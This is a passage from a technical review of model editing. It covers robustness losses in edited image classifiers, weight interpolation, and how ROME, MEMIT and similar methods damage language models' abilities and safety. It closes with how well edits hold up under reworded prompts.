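| Original | 76% | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| Edited | 75% | 46% | 80% | 62% |

The original-task penalty is 46 − 50 = −4 points. The edited model also lost one point on clear pictures, so about three of the four points are an extra weakness on blurred ones. The editing-task penalty is 62 − 80 = −18 points, but the edit did not cause all of that. The original model also loses 15 points when the vehicles are blurred, and the edited model still classifies blurred vehicles on snow far better than the original did. A negative editing-task penalty is normal for any classifier, so the penalty is mainly useful for comparing editing methods.

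### Losses by method

Both penalties were negative for all the methods Brown and colleagues compared. On the original task, they compared rewriting with local fine-tuning, using VGG16 models edited on the synthetic tasks. Rewriting lost less accuracy on ImageNet-C at every level of corruption, averaged over tasks, layers and types of corruption. The plotted results are for local fine-tuning, although their conclusion describes this as an advantage over fine-tuning the full model. Since both methods change a single layer, the comparison is evidence for restricting the rank of an edit, but it doesn't show that editing one layer is safer than editing many.

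The edits may also have differed in strength. For each method, Brown and colleagues kept the weights that gave the best accuracy on the editing task and then measured robustness. A model that learned the new task less thoroughly could have lost less robustness for that reason alone.

On the editing task, in both VGG16 and the ViT, rewriting again had the smallest penalty of three methods, followed by global fine-tuning for output collision and then global fine-tuning from a layer forward. Direct low-rank editing did poorly on this measure in both models, and fine-tuning the full model showed no consistent pattern.

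Brown and colleagues disclose two flaws in these experiments. First, the synthetic edits used some of the photographs from which ImageNet-C was made, so the edited models had trained on clean or repainted versions of a few test pictures. The overlap was at most 1.04% of the test photographs and averaged 0.215%. It would probably raise the edited models' scores, so it is unlikely to explain why they did worse. Second, the rewriting code subtracted the average key before calculating the summary of a layer's usual keys (the matrix $C$ in ROME's formula), which the published method doesn't do. Brown and colleagues suspected that the effect was small, because nearby normalisation layers limit how large the average can be, but they were still checking.

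### Mixing the original and edited weights

An editor who finds that an edit costs too much robustness can apply only part of it. If $W$ is the original weight matrix and $W'$ the edited one, the mixed weights are

$$W_a = (1-a)\,W + a\,W', \qquad 0 \le a \le 1$$

This is the formula for adding a task vector, with $a$ as the coefficient.

*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) used such mixtures to make CLIP more robust after fine-tuning. In *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (2022), Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues turned the idea into an editing method called PAINT. They fine-tuned CLIP on a task it did badly, mixed all its weights with the originals, and chose the value of $a$ with the best average accuracy on held-out pictures from the new task and from ImageNet. On nine tasks, accuracy rose by 15 to 60 percentage points, while ImageNet accuracy fell by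 less than one point. Stopping the training early, or penalising movement away from the original weights, gave a similar range of trade-offs between the two accuracies, but each trade-off needed its own training run, whereas mixing produces all of them from one. PAINT worked better in larger models, whose weights changed less during fine-tuning.

One-layer interpolation, or 1-LI, is PAINT with the fine-tuning confined to one layer. Brown and colleagues found that as $a$ increased, accuracy on the new task generally rose and accuracy on ImageNet generally fell. A graph of one against the other was roughly concave, so a partial edit could keep a larger share of the gain than of the loss. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a full edit gains 40 points on the new task and loses 10 on ImageNet. If the graph were a straight line, an edit that gained 20 points would lose 5, but on a concave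 curve it might lose only 2.

Brown and colleagues point out that this steady behaviour was not obvious in advance for a single layer. It can be proved when the edit changes only the last layer and the training loss is convex, as it is for standard classifiers. The loss is then convex along the line from $W$ to $W'$, so it cannot rise on the way to $W'$ if $W'$ is the minimum on that line. This argument does not cover a middle layer, because the layers after it are nonlinear. Other researchers have found networks in which the pattern fails, often after training had moved the weights a long way.

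The comparison between 1-LI and mixing the whole fine-tuned model came out differently on the three CLIP tasks:

| Task | Balance of new-task and ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on ImageNet-C at the same $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | The full model is better | Some single layers are better, but only when $a$ is near 1 |
| SVHN | The full model is better | Some single layers are better, but only when $a$ is near 1 |
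| KITTI | One later layer can be better | Single-layer editing can be better at every value measured |

Results on ImageNet-R were similar. The right-hand column needs careful reading because two models with the same $a$ may have learned the new task to different degrees. On MNIST and SVHN, mixing the full model gave the best new-task accuracy for a given loss on ordinary ImageNet. The case for 1-LI is strongest on KITTI, where it did well on both measures. The best layer to edit also depended on the task. Editing later layers worked worse than editing earlier ones on SVHN, but the layer that succeeded on KITTI was a later one.

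A classifier's accuracy on shifted images usually rises with its accuracy on ordinary ones. The fully fine-tuned MNIST and SVHN models should therefore have been more accurate on ImageNet-C than the models with one edited layer at every value of $a$, but they were not. Brown and colleagues suggest that these edited models may have some "effective robustness", meaning more accuracy on shifted data than their ordinary accuracy would predict. They leave the question for future work.

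In Brown et al.'s CLIP experiments, accuracy on the shifted ImageNet sets mostly fell as $a$ rose, so there was usually no setting that added the new skill without reducing robustness. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, by contrast, mixing raised accuracy under shift by 1 to 9 points over the original CLIP. The training data probably explains the difference. That paper fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on variants of ImageNet, so the training taught something useful for the test, whereas learning to read house numbers, as CLIP did in Brown et al.'s experiments, doesn't help it recognise a blurred dog.

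### Whether smaller edits are safer

Brown and colleagues write that the capacity of an update "cannot be the only factor in play", and some of their results contradict the idea that an editor should change as few weights as possible. Direct low-rank editing is as restricted as rewriting but had a worse editing-task penalty. With 1-LI, editing certain layers reduced accuracy on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R more than fine-tuning every layer did.

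Later work on image models supports the view that the location of an edit matters even when its size is fixed. In *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) corrected a ViT that mistook volleyballs for basketballs by fine-tuning three consecutive layers at a time. They tried all ten possible groups, first changing only the MLP layers and then only attention. Editing the MLPs in layers 8 to 10 gave the best balance between generalisation and locality, while editing attention was bad for locality. Size still had some effect, because their full method selects weights within those MLPs, and selecting fewer of them favoured locality.

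The best layers to edit also depend on the purpose of the edit. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, found that training the first few layers worked best for adapting a model to corrupted images, and that other layers worked best for other kinds of shift. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (2024) examined mixtures of original and fine-tuned CLIP weights and measured their sharpness, which is how quickly the loss rises when the weights change slightly. The sharpness of the whole model did not reliably predict accuracy on shifted data, but the sharpness of certain layers tracked it well.

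Research on forgetting has tested more directly whether the size of a weight change predicts the damage. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small network on two image tasks, fine-tuned it on one, and compared predictors of how much performance it lost on the other. Three measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58% of the variation. The KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' outputs on the new task explained 96%. In a language model with 3 billion weights, KL divergence explained 71%.

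They also found that reinforcement learning seemed to change relatively few weights, but only because their number format was too coarse to record very small changes. When they repeated the training in a finer format, the changes were no longer sparse but performance was identical. This suggests that sparsity was not the reason reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning. These experiments tested forgetting after fine-tuning, not how edited models handle shifted inputs, but they suggest that anyone editing a model should measure how much its outputs change instead of counting the changed weights.

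*Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (2026) provides some evidence on this question. It ranks a language model's weight matrices and updates only the highest-ranked ones, to reduce the model's ability to solve one set of mathematics problems. After 96 matrices were updated, the model solved 37 of 150 of these problems. After 104 were updated, it solved 39, and its performance on another mathematics test was damaged slightly more. The paper concludes that the choice of matrices matters and their number does not. A difference of two problems is weak evidence for this, since repeating the training with different random seeds gave results between 37 and 41. The paper has a stronger result on collateral damage, which was far greater when all the weights were updated than when only the selected ones were.

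The language-model edits described earlier support the same conclusion. DINM severely damaged Llama-3 by changing a single matrix, while task arithmetic changed weights throughout GPT-2 Large and did little damage. Restricting an edit to part of the model is a sensible first choice, but it doesn't guarantee a small effect.

### What carries over to language models

Mixing weights is the part of this work with the best support in language models. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging for Knowledge Editing*, used a method much like 1-LI on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned one MLP layer on new facts, kept only the largest changes, and averaged the result with the original model. The edits' success rate fell from 99.8% to 97.0%, but the score on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, rose from 63.6 to 75.2, above the 72.6 before any editing. The score on LogiQA, a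 reasoning test, rose from 24.4 to 33.0 but stayed below the original 37.9.

The size of the recovery is less certain on C-Eval, a Chinese knowledge test, because two tables in the paper give conflicting results. One shows almost no damage to repair, and the other shows a rise from 41.6 to 68.4. Mixing also reduced edit success more on a set of counterfactual statements, from 99.1% to 84.0%.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, mixed the weights of OpenLLaMA-3B from before and after training on human feedback about helpfulness and harmlessness. The training had weakened the model's translation and reading comprehension. Mixing gave a better compromise between the feedback score and other abilities than nearly all the alternatives they tried, including early stopping and LoRA. The effect again varied by layer, and mixing only the lowest layers improved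 both the feedback score and the other abilities. They therefore chose a separate coefficient for each part of the model.

Neither study measured performance on shifted inputs, so they support mixing as a way to protect general ability, not general robustness. The same gap affects the main finding of Brown and colleagues. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) found that editing damages language models, but it measured general benchmarks and safety, not performance on shifted inputs. Brown and colleagues' results do not support the claim that safety edits make language models less robust, and they should not be used to choose a layer or predict the size of a loss.

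There are good reasons to expect language models to differ from image models. Yang, Huang and colleagues note that text consists of discrete symbols that each carry a lot of meaning, whereas neighbouring pixels carry largely the same information. Blurring a photograph usually leaves the object recognisable, but deleting the word "not" can reverse a request. VGG16 has no attention, and a ViT lets every patch attend to every other one, while most language models attend only to earlier tokens. An image classifier also produces a single label, while a language model generates hundreds of tokens that each depend on those before them, so a small error can grow.

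The experiment's design transfers to language models more easily than its results. A researcher could give the original and edited models the same misspelt, translated or reformatted questions and calculate the original-task penalty directly. Matching the edits for strength, or testing several values of $a$, would remove one uncertainty in the comparison between rewriting and fine-tuning. Even a penalty close to zero would not show that the model had kept its resistance to jailbreaks, because jailbreaks, unlike the corruptions in ImageNet-C, are chosen to defeat a particular model.

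## How editing damages language models' abilities and safety

Most of the evidence on how editing damages language models comes from factual edits, such as changing which city a landmark is in. This evidence matters for safety because safety edits often use the same formulas (DELMAN, for example, uses MEMIT's), and because developers who correct a fact in a chat model expect it to keep refusing harmful requests. The damage depends heavily on the number of edits. One edit usually does little measurable harm, though there are dramatic exceptions, while a sequence of a hundred can leave a model unable to answer anything.

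### Single factual edits

Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Can Hurt General Abilities of Large Language Models*, edited GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion-weight versions of LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2 using ROME, MEMIT, KN and MEND. KN (Knowledge Neurons) finds the neurons most closely linked to a fact and adds scaled word vectors to their weights. MEND trains a second network that converts the gradient from a training example into a compact weight change. The new facts came from zsRE. They tested the models before and after editing on eight tasks unrelated to the edits: school mathematics, judging whether one sentence implies another, two kinds of question answering, choosing a reply in a dialogue, summarising, finding names in a text, and judging whether a review is positive.

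A single KN edit reduced the performance of GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-1 to nearly zero on all eight tasks, and LLaMA-2's performance collapsed after two edits. These edits changed less than 1% of the weights.

Other methods did far less harm. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* tested Llama-2-7B after a single CounterFact edit by ROME, MEMIT, MEND or PMET, a method related to MEMIT. Every score on four benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and common sense stayed within one percentage point of the unedited model's. Mistral-7B was just as stable when edited with the same methods, except MEND, which was not tested on it.

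An editing method that is safe for one fact may not be safe for another. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024), Wanli Yang and colleagues reported that a single ROME edit can make a model collapse, with large losses across many benchmarks. Running a full set of benchmarks after every edit would take too long, so they proposed checking perplexity, which they found closely tracked the benchmark losses.

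Akshat Gupta and colleagues replied in *Rebuilding ROME*, also from 2024, that these collapses come from ROME's code and not from its formula. The formula uses a single key $k$, an average over several random opening texts. The original code used this average key, $\bar{k}$, in some places and the key from the plain prompt, $k_0$, in others:

$$\Delta = \frac{(v - Wk_0)\,(C^{-1}\bar{k})^\top}{\bar{k}^\top C^{-1} k_0}$$

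With one key throughout, the denominator is $k^\top C^{-1} k$, which is always positive. With two different keys, it can be close to zero, which makes the edit very large. For example, let $C$ be the identity matrix, $\bar{k} = (1, 0)$ and $k_0 = (0.05, 1)$. The denominator is 0.05, so the edit is 20 times as large as it would be with a denominator of 1. When Gupta and colleagues used the same key throughout, they no longer saw sudden collapses, even in long sequences of edits.

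This reply means older results may exaggerate the danger of ROME's formula. Gu and colleagues and *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* both ran ROME through the EasyEdit toolkit, so a flaw in the toolkit's code would affect both sets of results. The reply doesn't explain the collapses under KN, which uses a different calculation. Measuring perplexity after each edit takes little compute and would catch a collapse from either cause.

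### Long sequences of factual edits

Gu and colleagues found that sequential editing, which inserts facts one after another, and batch editing, which inserts several in one operation, both damaged models. Scores fluctuated but generally fell as sequential edits accumulated, and in most cases a single batch edit did more damage when the batch was larger.

*Should We Really Edit Language Models?* gives more detailed figures for sequential edits. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, where random guessing scores about 25%. A dash means the paper gives no result.

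| Method | Model | Unedited | 10 edits | 20 edits | 50 edits | 100 edits | 500 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Llama-2-7B | 45.9% | 45.7% | 44.2% | 27.0% | 0.1% | – |
| ROME | Mistral-7B | 62.3% | 62.3% | 61.5% | 38.6% | 0% | – |
| MEMIT | Llama-2-7B | 45.9% | 45.7% | 45.8% | 45.7% | 44.3% | 0% |
| MEMIT | Mistral-7B | 62.3% | 62.6% | 62.5% | 62.1% | 24.6% | 0% |
| PMET | Llama-2-7B | 45.9% | 45.9% | 45.9% | 45.9% | 45.9% | 45.6% |
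| PMET | Mistral-7B | 62.3% | 62.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MEND | Llama-2-7B | 45.9% | 45.7% | 45.8% | 45.9% | 45.8% | 45.8% |
| KN | Llama-2-7B | 45.9% | 0% | – | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KN | Mistral-7B | 62.3% | 62.3% | – | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A score of zero is much worse than guessing and means that the model has stopped giving usable answers. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, models responded to every prompt with empty text or random characters, which the paper calls the muting effect.

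The decline can begin with fluent but wrong answers. One test question described a program with 60 downloads in its first month, three times as many in the second, and 30% fewer in the third than in the second. The unedited Llama-2-7B correctly gave a total of 366. It still did so after ten ROME edits, but it answered 9 after 50 edits and gave no answer after 100. With MEMIT, it answered 306 after 50 edits and 126 after 100, and its working looked reasonable at a glance.

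Testing only on MMLU can miss this stage. After 100 MEMIT edits, Llama-2-7B lost 3% of its MMLU score but 32% of its score on GSM8K, the mathematics benchmark. After ten PMET edits, Mistral-7B's MMLU score barely changed, but its score on a test of common sense fell from 69.5% to 37.9%. These figures contradict the paper's conclusion that editing harms different abilities roughly equally.

The safest method also depends on the model. PMET appeared harmless in Llama-2-7B for 1,000 edits but destroyed Mistral-7B's performance within 20. Stable scores do not prove that a method is good, because the paper did not measure how many edits succeeded, and a method that barely changed the model would look equally safe.

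### Whether larger and instruction-tuned models resist damage

*Should We Really Edit Language Models?* also concludes that editing causes fewer side effects in larger models. Its evidence comes from the Pythia family of models, which differ mainly in size.

| Number of weights | MMLU, unedited | MMLU after 10 ROME edits |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 24.4% | 0% |
| 410 million | 26.1% | 0% |
| 1 billion | 25.5% | 25.5% |
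| 2.8 billion | 28.0% | 22.7% |
| 6.9 billion | 25.7% | 1.9% |
| 12 billion | 26.2% | 2.6% |

The two smallest models collapsed and the next two kept most of their scores, but the two largest did almost as badly as the smallest. All six scored close to chance before editing, so the test mainly detects whether a model can still produce an answer rather than how much knowledge an edit destroys. MEMIT did no clear damage to models of any size with up to 100 edits, although the results for the models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights are identical in every entry, which suggests a copying error.

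The evidence on instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, is also mixed. After 50 ROME edits, the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B kept 77% of its MMLU score, compared with 62% for the base version. But after 100 MEMIT edits, the instruction-tuned version scored zero, while the base version still scored 24.6%. For Llama-2-7B, MEMIT did less damage to the chat version than to the base version. The chat version's ROME results may have come from the wrong model, because they are nearly the same as the base model's. Even after a single edit, the chat version's mathematics score drops from 20.3% to the base model's 15.3%. A developer can't rely on either size or instruction tuning for protection.

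### Safety after factual edits

The same study tested safety with TruthfulQA, 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and ToxiGen, in which the model classifies 940 statements as hateful or not. The paper concludes that even dozens of edits compromise safety, but after 20 edits the TruthfulQA scores of the two instruction-tuned models had fallen by at most about one point. After 50 ROME edits, the scores had fallen by 5 points for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 13 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, but by then the models' general ability had also fallen sharply.

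There is better evidence that editing can reduce truthfulness separately from general ability. After 100 MEMIT edits, Llama-2-7B-Chat's TruthfulQA score fell from 30.2% to 24.7%, while its MMLU score barely changed (45.2% to 44.9%), so testing only on MMLU would not have revealed the loss of truthfulness.

Some safety scores rose after 100 edits. Mistral-7B's ToxiGen accuracy, for example, went from 42.5% to 56.7% with ROME, but the edited model scored zero on MMLU. The researchers suspect that disrupting the model's knowledge raised the ToxiGen score. A more specific explanation may be that the broken models gave every statement the same label. They repeatedly scored exactly 56.67% or 43.33% on ToxiGen, which add up to 100%, as would happen if some always answered "hateful" and others always answered "not hateful". The higher score is therefore not evidence that the model became safer.

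The published safety scores are also questionable because the PMET results for Llama-2-7B match the ROME results almost digit for digit up to 100 edits, even though the two methods affected the model's other abilities very differently. Neither safety test measures refusal, since TruthfulQA consists of factual questions and ToxiGen is a classification task.

In *Safety Arithmetic*, Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) directly tested refusals after a single edit. They wrote about 40 harmless questions with answers, on subjects such as sleep, standardised testing, propaganda and the effects of bullying. They used ROME to insert one answer into Llama-2-7B-Chat, producing an edited model for each of five collections of harmful requests. The table shows the share of responses that GPT-4 judged harmful, along with the results of two versions of a repair.

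| Collection | Original model | After a harmless edit | After repairing the weights | After the full repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 19.8% | 25.2% | 12.3% | 6.0% |
| DangerousQA | 8.5% | 13.5% | 9.0% | 4.0% |
| HarmfulQA | 24.0% | 25.2% | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| NicheHazardQA | 31.6% | 38.4% | 3.1% | 2.1% |
| HEx-PHI | 42.4% | 43.6% | 20.9% | 7.0% |

The rate of harmful answers rose on all five collections, by 1 to 7 percentage points. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the increase amounts to only four more harmful answers on HEx-PHI's 330 requests and ten more on DangerousQA's roughly 200. The original rates are also high for this model, perhaps because the prompt told it to give only the answer.

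In one of the paper's examples, the edit inserted an accurate answer about how bullying affects its victims. The model had refused to explain how to control people through fear before the edit, but afterwards it listed intimidation, threats and violence as tactics. One possible reason is that, under ROME's formula, an edit also affects other inputs whose keys overlap with the edited one, so inserting a direct answer on a sensitive subject might make direct answers more likely on related subjects. Hazra and colleagues did not compare these edits with edits on unrelated subjects such as geography, so it is unclear whether the subject matters or whether any ROME edit would have a similar effect.

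### Repairing an edited model

The repair by Hazra and colleagues has two stages, and only the first changes the weights.

1. Make a task vector for harmful behaviour by fine-tuning a copy of the original chat model on harmful questions and answers.
2. Keep only the edited layer and the layers directly before and after it. Within these, keep the largest entries of the vector and set the rest to zero.
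3. Subtract two to three times the trimmed vector from the edited model.
4. While the model runs, add a safety vector to its activations at every layer and token. This vector is the main direction of difference between the model's activity on safe and unsafe answers to about 30 questions. After adding it, rescale the activations to their previous length.

Subtracting the whole vector left 24.7% of answers on NicheHazardQA harmful, while subtracting a trimmed version left 3.1%. In a separate test, Hazra and colleagues found that keeping more of the vector lowered MMLU scores, and they settled on keeping 10%.

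The full repair made the model considerably safer than it was before the edit. The harm vector's training data came from NicheHazardQA, which is also one of the five test collections, so the other four give a fairer measure of the improvement. On a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the edited model refused 16.1% both before and after the repair, so the safety gain did not come from refusing more of these requests. Hazra and colleagues did not report general benchmark results for the edited model. When they applied their method to the unedited Llama-2, MMLU accuracy fell from 46.9% to 45.6%.

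*Should We Really Edit Language Models?* warns that someone with access to a model's weights can also use editing methods to insert harmful content.

### How safety edits compare

Models usually receive only a few safety edits, so the results for 50 or 100 factual edits do not apply to them directly. But each safety edit must change the response to thousands of possible requests instead of one answer, so even one edit can have side effects. Rescaling edits typically lower MMLU accuracy by a few points, and a single DINM edit changed most of Llama-3's answers to harmless instructions. Researchers have tried repeated safety edits only in short runs, with ten DINM edits and four rounds of DELMAN. These runs are too short to show whether safety edits would cause the kind of collapse seen after long sequences of factual edits.

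### Drift from the original weights

One proposed cause of the damage is that successive edits move the weights too far from their trained values. The final version of the work by Gu and colleagues, *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, measures this for ROME edits to GPT-2 XL. It compares the change in each weight with the size of the original weight:

$$\delta_{ij} = \left|\frac{\Delta W_{ij}}{W_{ij}}\right|$$

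| Sequential edits | Total change in the weights | Weights changed by more than 7.7% | Weights changed by more than 17.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,079 | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 27,072 | 49.2% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 52,245 | 67.4% | 46.2% |
| 15 | 63,247 | 72.8% | 52.2% |

Measured by the sum of the absolute changes, fifteen edits moved the weights about seven times as far as one edit did, so the edits partly cancelled one another but still moved the matrix steadily away from its starting point. The researchers call this overfitting, meaning that the weights fit the new facts but fit everything else worse.

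Growth in the weights' norm is a related explanation. The norm is a measure of a matrix's overall size, and for an edit $\Delta$,

$$\lVert W + \Delta \rVert^2 = \lVert W \rVert^2 + 2\langle W, \Delta \rangle + \lVert \Delta \rVert^2$$

The middle term multiplies each original weight by its change and adds up the results. If the changes are unrelated to the original weights, this term is close to zero, and every edit increases the matrix's norm. The edited layer then tends to add longer vectors to the residual stream, which could outweigh the contributions of other layers, as excessive rescaling may also do. The figures above are compatible with this explanation but do not test it, because they measure distance from the original weights, and a matrix can move far from those weights without its norm growing.

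To limit the drift, the researchers propose RECT (Relative Change in Weight), which calculates an edit as usual, keeps the changes with the highest $\delta$, and sets the others to zero. In the table's invented example with four weights, RECT keeps the top 50%.

| Weight | Original value | Proposed change | $\delta$ | Change after RECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
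| 3 | 1.0 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The change to the first weight is twice as large as the change to the second, but RECT drops it because it is small relative to the weight. This assumes that the largest relative changes encode the new fact and the rest are mostly noise.

With RECT, keeping the top 40% of changes preserved more than 94% of the edits' reliability and generalisation, and improved locality. This worked better than keeping a random 40% or using principal component analysis to compress the edit to its main directions. Keeping only 20% could weaken the edits. In GPT-2 XL, RECT preserved more of the model's ability to summarise and answer questions, but sentiment analysis remained a problem. The researchers did not establish whether the method would work for longer sequences.

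RECT changes fewer weights than ROME, but its edits usually have a higher rank, because ROME's change has rank one and setting scattered entries of it to zero generally raises the rank. Zeroing entries also means that the edited matrix no longer maps the key exactly to the new value. RECT reduced both the weights' drift and the damage, which is some evidence that drift causes damage. But drift cannot be the whole explanation, because Shenfeld and colleagues found that it predicted forgetting after fine-tuning much less well than changes in the model's outputs did.

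### Distorted representations

A second explanation concerns what happens to the vectors that represent related things. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) studied this in a small two-layer transformer trained on artificial facts about 2,048 numbered entities. They arranged the entities around a ring in three different random orders. Each fact gives the entity that lies one to four steps clockwise or anticlockwise from another in one of these orders. After training, the model's internal vectors for the entities also formed rings.

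The researchers then used ROME to change one fact at a time. Some edits corrected one of the model's mistakes, and others replaced a right answer with a wrong one between one and four steps away around the ring. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on facts from an order that ROME was supposed to protect.

| Type of question | Correcting a mistake | Wrong by 1 step | Wrong by 2 steps | Wrong by 3 steps | Wrong by 4 steps |
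|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts seen in training | −22.6 | −1.9 | −66.7 | −75.5 | −75.4 |
| Unseen facts that reverse a known one | −22.5 | −1.8 | −66.9 | −75.7 | −75.7 |
| Unseen combinations of two facts | −31.9 | −5.3 | −71.2 | −78.7 | −78.9 |

Even a true correction did substantial damage. A false answer two steps away did far more damage than one next door, although both edits changed a single fact. To relate these losses to the model's internal vectors, Nishi and colleagues measured the distance between every pair of entities before and after the edit. If $D$ is the original table of distances and $D'$ the edited one, the distortion is

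$$R = \frac{\lVert D' - D \rVert_F}{\lVert D \rVert_F}$$

The subscript $F$ means that the norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. $R$ is 0 if nothing moves. It responds to changes in scale as well as in arrangement, so it is 1 if every distance doubles, even though the ring keeps its shape. For the protected order, average distortion rose from 1.8 for edits that were wrong by one step to 20.8 for two steps and 27.3 for four. Among the corrective edits, distortion explained about 90% of the variation in accuracy losses.

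The proposed explanation is that facts about related entities share a structure, which breaks when an edit moves one entity a long way. The experiment comes close to testing cause and effect, because the researchers controlled how far each false answer was from the true one. They do not claim a formal proof, and edits that move an entity farther may also do damage in other ways, such as by requiring larger weight changes.

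They found a similar pattern in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose internal vectors place the months roughly in a ring. They used MEMIT to insert 36 false statements about the months, in batches of four. For instance, the edits changed the month that comes eight months after January from September to August, July or June. The further the false month was from the true one, the more the ring broke up and the more the model's score fell on a broad reasoning test unrelated to months. This makes the toy result more relevant to real models, although 36 contradictory statements about one small topic are an unusually severe set of edits. The experiments did not measure refusals, so they do not show whether the same mechanism caused the increase in harmful answers that Hazra and colleagues found.

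### Spill-over to similar wording

Edits may also spread to prompts that use the same words but ask about something else. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, first looked for this confusion in unedited models. They gave each model a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a third sentence that reused much of the wording with a different meaning. Often the model's internal vectors for the sentence and its paraphrase were not the closest pair, as they should have been if the vectors reflected meaning. The problem shrank in later layers but did not disappear.

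They then made 2,000 sequential factual edits to Llama-3-8B with AlphaEdit, a method related to ROME that tries not to change how the model handles other inputs. For each edit, they wrote two kinds of test prompt about other subjects. One kind kept the edit's wording but changed the subject, and the other asked for the same unrelated facts in very different words. The table compares the edited model's next-token predictions with the original model's.

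| Measure | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| The most likely token changed | 56.6% | 49.3% |
| Probability that moved between the 20 likeliest tokens | 56.1% | 49.3% |
| An inserted answer appeared among the 50 likeliest tokens | 8.5% | 4.3% |

The second row pools the 20 most likely tokens from both models. An inserted answer is one that the edits had given for the same kind of fact, such as a new city in a question about a different landmark. Such answers appeared about twice as often when the prompt's wording was similar to that of the edits, which is direct evidence that edits leak into similar prompts.

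But the effect of wording is small compared with the overall disruption. After 2,000 edits, the most likely token had changed for almost half of the prompts that shared neither the subject nor the wording of the edit. A changed token is not always a mistake, since the original model may have been wrong or the new token may begin an equally good answer, but an editor would want far fewer changes on unrelated questions. Rizwan and colleagues recommend testing any intervention on prompts that copy its wording but request different information. For a safety edit, these would be harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones used to make the edit, and they would also help to reveal over-refusal.

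The three explanations are compatible. Large weight changes could distort the representations of related things, and shared wording could determine which other prompts the distortion affects. No experiment here tests all three together, so their relative importance is unknown.

### The lack of tests on shifted inputs

All this evidence concerns general ability, safety or unrelated facts, and none of it measures Brown and colleagues' original-task penalty. Measuring that penalty requires shifted versions of ordinary inputs, and the eight tasks that Gu and colleagues used include none. A fall in a standard MMLU score also doesn't show whether the edited model would do even worse if the questions contained spelling mistakes or came in an unusual format.

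The experiment by Nishi and colleagues comes closest. They describe the unseen facts and combinations as out-of-distribution. After a corrective edit, the model lost 31.9 points on the unseen combinations and 22.6 on facts from training. The larger loss could mean that editing does extra harm on unfamiliar questions, but a combination requires the model to get two steps right, so damage to single facts would add up even if unfamiliarity made no difference. The test also uses new questions in a clean artificial format rather than shifted versions of familiar ones.

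Rizwan and colleagues reworded ordinary factual prompts, but they counted changed predictions instead of wrong ones, and they chose the rewordings to differ from the edit, not to make the questions harder. Their results therefore can't be converted into an original-task penalty. None of these experiments shows whether editing makes a language model less robust in the sense that Brown and colleagues measured.

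## Whether the edited behaviour holds on new inputs

An edit can leave the rest of a model undamaged and still fail because the model gives the new answer only to questions that closely resemble the one used for the edit. Most evidence on edit robustness again comes from edited facts, where a tester can check for one right answer.

### Rewording, context and doubt

Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, edited single facts in Llama-2-7B-chat and then asked for each fact in ways a real user might. They counted an edit as successful if the new answer appeared anywhere in the reply, and also recorded how often the old answer appeared. The passages in the table come from the subject's Wikipedia page, with the old answer removed. IKE, the last method, puts the new fact in the prompt with some worked examples and changes no weights.

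| Prompt (CounterFact) | ROME, new answer | MEMIT, new answer | MEMIT, old answer | IKE, new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own prompt | 99.9% | 99.9% | – | 99.7% |
| Reworded | 74.7% | 78.2% | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| Fill in the blank | 66.7% | 73.4% | 5.5% | 97.8% |
| After a passage about the subject | 55.7% | 81.2% | 14.5% | 93.2% |
| After a passage, with a pronoun for the subject | 21.3% | 39.6% | 27.3% | 83.5% |
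| The user doubts the answer | 16.9% | 24.2% | 33.9% | 1.3% |

MEMIT worked fairly well when the prompt included a passage, but its success halved when the question referred to the subject by a pronoun. Its edits act mainly at the subject's name, which in the pronoun test appeared only in the passage. IKE did better than both weight edits on every variation of the benchmark's prompt except those expressing doubt. This supports the view of Anwar and colleagues that an instruction in the prompt is a strong baseline. The results for doubt are harder to interpret because one of the two prompts expressing it suggests the old answer, and a model might also abandon a fact it learned in pretraining when a user objects.

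In another test, GPT-4 played a user who steered a conversation towards the edited fact without stating it. In 19 of 50 conversations, the model edited with MEMIT went back to the old answer, and in 11 it rejected the new answer without settling on either. One edit changed the author of the novel *Misery* to the biologist Richard Dawkins. When the conversation turned to Dawkins's profession, the model called him a biologist and then contradicted its earlier claim that he wrote the book.

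Well-known facts were the hardest to edit robustly. For the most popular subjects, ROME's success on reworded prompts was 9 to 21 percentage points below its average, depending on the measure of popularity. Editing benchmarks mostly use obscure subjects, so their scores probably overstate how well edits work on the facts people ask about most.

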